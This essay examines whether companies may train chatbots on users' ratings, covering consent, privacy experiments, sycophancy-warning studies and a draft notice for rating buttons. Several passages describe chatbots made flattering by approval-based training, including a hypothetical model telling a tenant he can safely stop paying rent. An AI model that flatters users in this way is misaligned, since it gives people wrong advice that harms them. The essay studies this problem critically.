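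The argument from effects on others is strongest where those effects are hard to notice, as with personal advice, and much weaker where users can judge for themselves, as with the length of a reply. One can object that customers affect one another all the time, and that those who love an unpopular dish have no right to be consulted before a restaurant drops it. But they can see that the dish has gone from the menu, and a change in how much a chatbot flatters people is much harder to see.

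### Feedback as work

Companies pay raters to compare replies but get similar signals from users for free. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has long argued that people should be paid for the data they supply. Others care more about power than money. Cooper and Zafiroglu, who surveyed early ChatGPT users, argue that its feedback features encourage quick individual judgements and discourage users from discussing what such systems should be for. Kane ends with collective refusal, citing Californian rideshare drivers who have begun to organise against self-driving cars.

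An ordinary user would earn very little from being paid for ratings. If a thumbs-up takes two seconds and a rater earns $15 an hour, the click is worth about 0.8 cents. A billion clicks would come to around $8 million, which might matter to a users' organisation. Payment would also attract people who click for the money without reading the reply.

The case is stronger for experts. A developer who spends ten minutes each working day correcting a coding assistant does about 37 hours of this work a year. She does it to get her own code right, so it isn't simply unpaid labour for the company. Still, like the photographers on Unsplash, she may be helping to train a competitor, which gives her a reason to bargain.

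A collective say in training would suit casual users better than payment. For example, a company could show a panel of users which behaviour a new reward signal reinforces and let them object before the signal is used in training. It would be hard to find panel members who are typical of the company's users. Volunteers would probably be enthusiasts, so the company would do better to invite users at random and pay them for their time.

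### Where the views part

Two imaginary cases show how these views differ. In the first, a company secretly trains on the woman's chat, nobody reads it, nothing leaks and the model improves. In the second, she knowingly agrees to the training, but ratings like hers make the model more flattering, and it tells another tenant that he can safely stop paying rent.

| View | Secret training that harms nobody | Agreed training that harms a stranger |
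|---|---|---|
| Ordinary improvement | Wrongs nobody | A faulty product, which the company should fix |
| Research consent | Wrongs her | Doesn't wrong her, since she agreed |
| Silence for the data | Wrongs nobody, and telling her could have spoiled the signal | A faulty product, which telling her didn't prevent |
| Effects on others | The model's other users should have known | Wrongs the other tenant |
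| Feedback as work | She gets no pay and no say | Her agreement gave her no say over the reward |

Anyone who thinks secret use is wrong in itself will object to the first case no matter how well it turns out, while someone who thinks only harm can be a wrong will not.

They also disagree about whether a rating is speech, data or work. If it is speech, the woman has given her opinion and the company may listen, although people normally know who their audience is. If it is data, she should control where it goes. If it is work, she should get something for it. But a single click can be more than one of these. The thumbs-up is a small piece of speech, the conversation that goes with it is data, quite possibly private, and a year of expert corrections looks a lot like work. So it makes sense to tell her who is listening to her opinion, to ask before taking the conversation, and to negotiate with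 people whose corrections amount to a serious contribution.

### Showing the trade or hiding it behind a click

None of this helps if users don't read what the company tells them. In *Why Are Privacy Preferences Inconsistent?*, Svirsky (2018) offered online workers an extra 50 cents to log in with Facebook before answering a short survey about health and money. Logging in revealed their name, profile picture and email address. When the screen showed the choice plainly, 67% turned down the money and stayed anonymous.

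Another group saw two bonuses 50 cents apart. They knew that one of the two would require giving up their anonymity, and they could find out which with one free, instant click. Most (56%) didn't click, and only 40% of the group stayed anonymous.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what the hidden setting did to the people who didn't look. Fewer than 4% of the group took the smaller bonus without clicking, so about 36% must have clicked and then stayed anonymous. If the clickers would have chosen the same way with everything in view, the rest of the 67% has to come from people who didn't click:

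$$\frac{67 - 36}{56} \approx 55\%$$

About half of those who didn't look would have kept their data private if the screen had shown them the trade. With around 130 people in each group, this estimate could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

In the published version, *Privacy and Information Avoidance* (Svirsky, 2022), people didn't behave this way when the choice was between two sums of money. This suggests they were avoiding an unwelcome fact about privacy in particular, rather than just being confused or too lazy to click.

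By chance, Svirsky had run an earlier version weeks before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which revealed that a political consultancy had harvested data from nearly 90 million Facebook accounts. When the setting was hidden, the share of people staying anonymous rose from 40% to 58% at the height of the scandal, then fell to 46% about six weeks later. The share hardly changed when the choice was in plain view. The news seems to have made people check the hidden setting for a while without changing how much they valued privacy, so a company can't rely on press coverage as a substitute for a notice.

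*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reports a newer field experiment and attributes such inconsistency instead to uncertainty about the risks. If people are unsure what could happen to their data, concrete facts in a notice should help, but if they are avoiding bad news, some will look away from even a short one. Either way, the facts belong beside the button, not behind a "Learn more" link.

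A notice about ratings should leave out reassurances such as "We take your privacy seriously". In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker studied privacy choices in an experiment with digital currency at MIT. They list reassuring but irrelevant information about privacy among the things that distort people's choices. They also found that even small differences in the effort of navigating affected how well people protected themselves.

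### Warnings about flattery

If training on approval makes chatbots flatter people, a company might hope to compensate with a warning. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people, who discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw no label, while others saw one of three versions of a banner above the whole conversation. The first version said only that the chatbot was an AI, and it made no detectable difference to anything measured. The second added "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

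The table shows how the two stronger labels changed people's answers, in standard deviations.

| | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they had been in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

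Only the changes in the first three rows are statistically clear. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change what people think of the chatbot without reliably reducing its influence on them.

The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The estimated fall in people's belief that they had been in the right is nearly as large as the fall in how objective the chatbot seemed, and given the margins of error, it could be about 0.2. The labels may therefore have weakened the flattery's influence a little. But even a fall of 0.2 is small. If one person who saw the label and one who didn't were chosen at random, the one who saw it would be less sure of being right only about 56% of the time.

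None of the labels explained that users' approval helps to train chatbots to agree, and nobody knows whether a label that did would work better. For now, a company has no good evidence that warning users protects them from a flattering model, so it has to fix the training reward. A notice at the rating button has a more modest purpose, which is to let users know what they are about to do while they can still decide not to do it.

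### Being told and being asked

In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg tested which details of a study affect whether people agree to join it. They showed 157 Americans 12 invitations each to imaginary studies that involved talking to a chatbot, and asked whether they would take part. The invitations varied in seven ways, including how long the researchers would keep the data and whether they would use it to train the model.

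Anonymity mattered most. People accepted over 80% of the studies that promised full anonymity, about 60% of those where the conversation might still identify them, and about 40% of those that linked the conversation to their name and email address. A rated chat is usually in one of the last two groups, because removing a user ID leaves identifying details in the text, such as a landlord's name.

People were also more willing to take part if the researchers promised to tell them about later uses of their data. Letting them opt in or out made no further difference on average. This seems to favour a plain notice over a request for consent, but there was an exception in a case much like the use of ratings. When identifiable data would be used to improve the model in general, people felt more comfortable and more trusting if they could opt in than if they would only be told about it. This is only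 weak evidence, because it comes from one of many comparisons in a fairly small sample.

People were also significantly more willing to take part if training would tailor the chatbot to their own needs than if there was no training, but not if it would improve accuracy in general. A notice therefore has to make clear whether ratings will be used to tailor the chatbot to the user or to improve it in general.

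These studies were hypothetical, and the descriptions of training mentioned its benefits but not its risks. Alzughbi and colleagues warn against treating people's indifference as permission to protect them less. The same warning applies to products, where many users who seem indifferent to the practice have never heard of it.

### What belongs beside the button

The notice should first say that ratings help train a model other people also use. A thumb icon hides this more than anything else, and knowing it would most change how a careful person rates. The notice should then say what is sent with the rating, because someone can't sensibly decide whether to send a whole conversation if she thinks she is sending one click.

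The notice should say who may read the chat, since many users haven't heard that a company's staff might. It should also say how long the company will keep the chat. Participants in Alzughbi and colleagues' study treated two months and four years much alike but disliked "indefinitely", so any definite limit is better than none. The notice should also say whether users can change their minds, because many people wrongly think that deleting a chat removes its influence on a model.

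The hardest part of the notice is saying what the training rewards. "Replies that users like" is short and accurate. "Better answers" would be too flattering to the company, because a thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply, not that the reply was right. The notice can leave out the exact weight of each signal, since that would help attackers more than honest users.

Here is a draft of 55 words, to appear when someone presses either thumb and before anything is sent:

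> We use your rating to train a model that other people use, which makes it more likely to give replies that users like. Rating a reply also sends us this whole chat, even if you turned training off. Our staff and contractors may read it. We keep it for up to five years. You can withdraw it until training starts, but not afterwards.

Two buttons of equal size, "Send" and "Cancel", would appear below the notice. The company is imaginary, but the five-year limit is Anthropic's and the exception for people who have opted out is OpenAI's. The notice's last sentence would commit the company to building a way for users to find and remove a rating before training starts.

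The notice may well lead to fewer ratings, and someone who sees training as ordinary improvement would say it frightens people about something harmless. Some people would stop rating just because they can't be bothered with another box. To reduce that loss, the company could show the full text for the first few ratings and whenever the facts change, and a single line such as "Sends this chat for training" the rest of the time. If many people still cancelled after reading the notice, that would suggest they had never been happy to send their chats.

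A defender of research consent would object most to the words "even if you turned training off", and they would be right. The woman has already said no, and telling her about the exception doesn't justify it. A company that honoured the opt-out could delete those words. It could also add a third button that sends the rating without the chat. A reward model can't learn from a thumbs-up without the reply it refers to, but the company could still count the rating when comparing two versions.

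The phrase "replies that users like" might lead people to rate with strangers in mind. This would worry those who want natural behaviour, but it could improve ratings of personal advice. The three-group trial would show how much ratings changed and whether the explanation or attention alone caused the change.

The objection about effects on other people is harder to answer, because only people who rate see the notice, and the tenant who gets the flattering advice never does. He would need the company to publish what it rewards and to test for sycophancy before each release, and no wording of the notice can replace those measures.

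People who regard feedback as work would point out that the company is asking users for something without offering anything in return. It could at least give users a short report every few months on the changes their ratings had led to, including any it had to reverse. This would take little effort and would let users dispute specific changes.

A notice at the rating button also doesn't reach people whose behaviour trains a model without a rating. A developer who keeps a suggested edit never presses that button, and showing her a notice at every keystroke would make the tool unusable. The tool could instead show her one sentence beside the control that turns training off, when she first switches the feature on: "When you keep, change or delete a suggestion, we use that to train the model for everyone."
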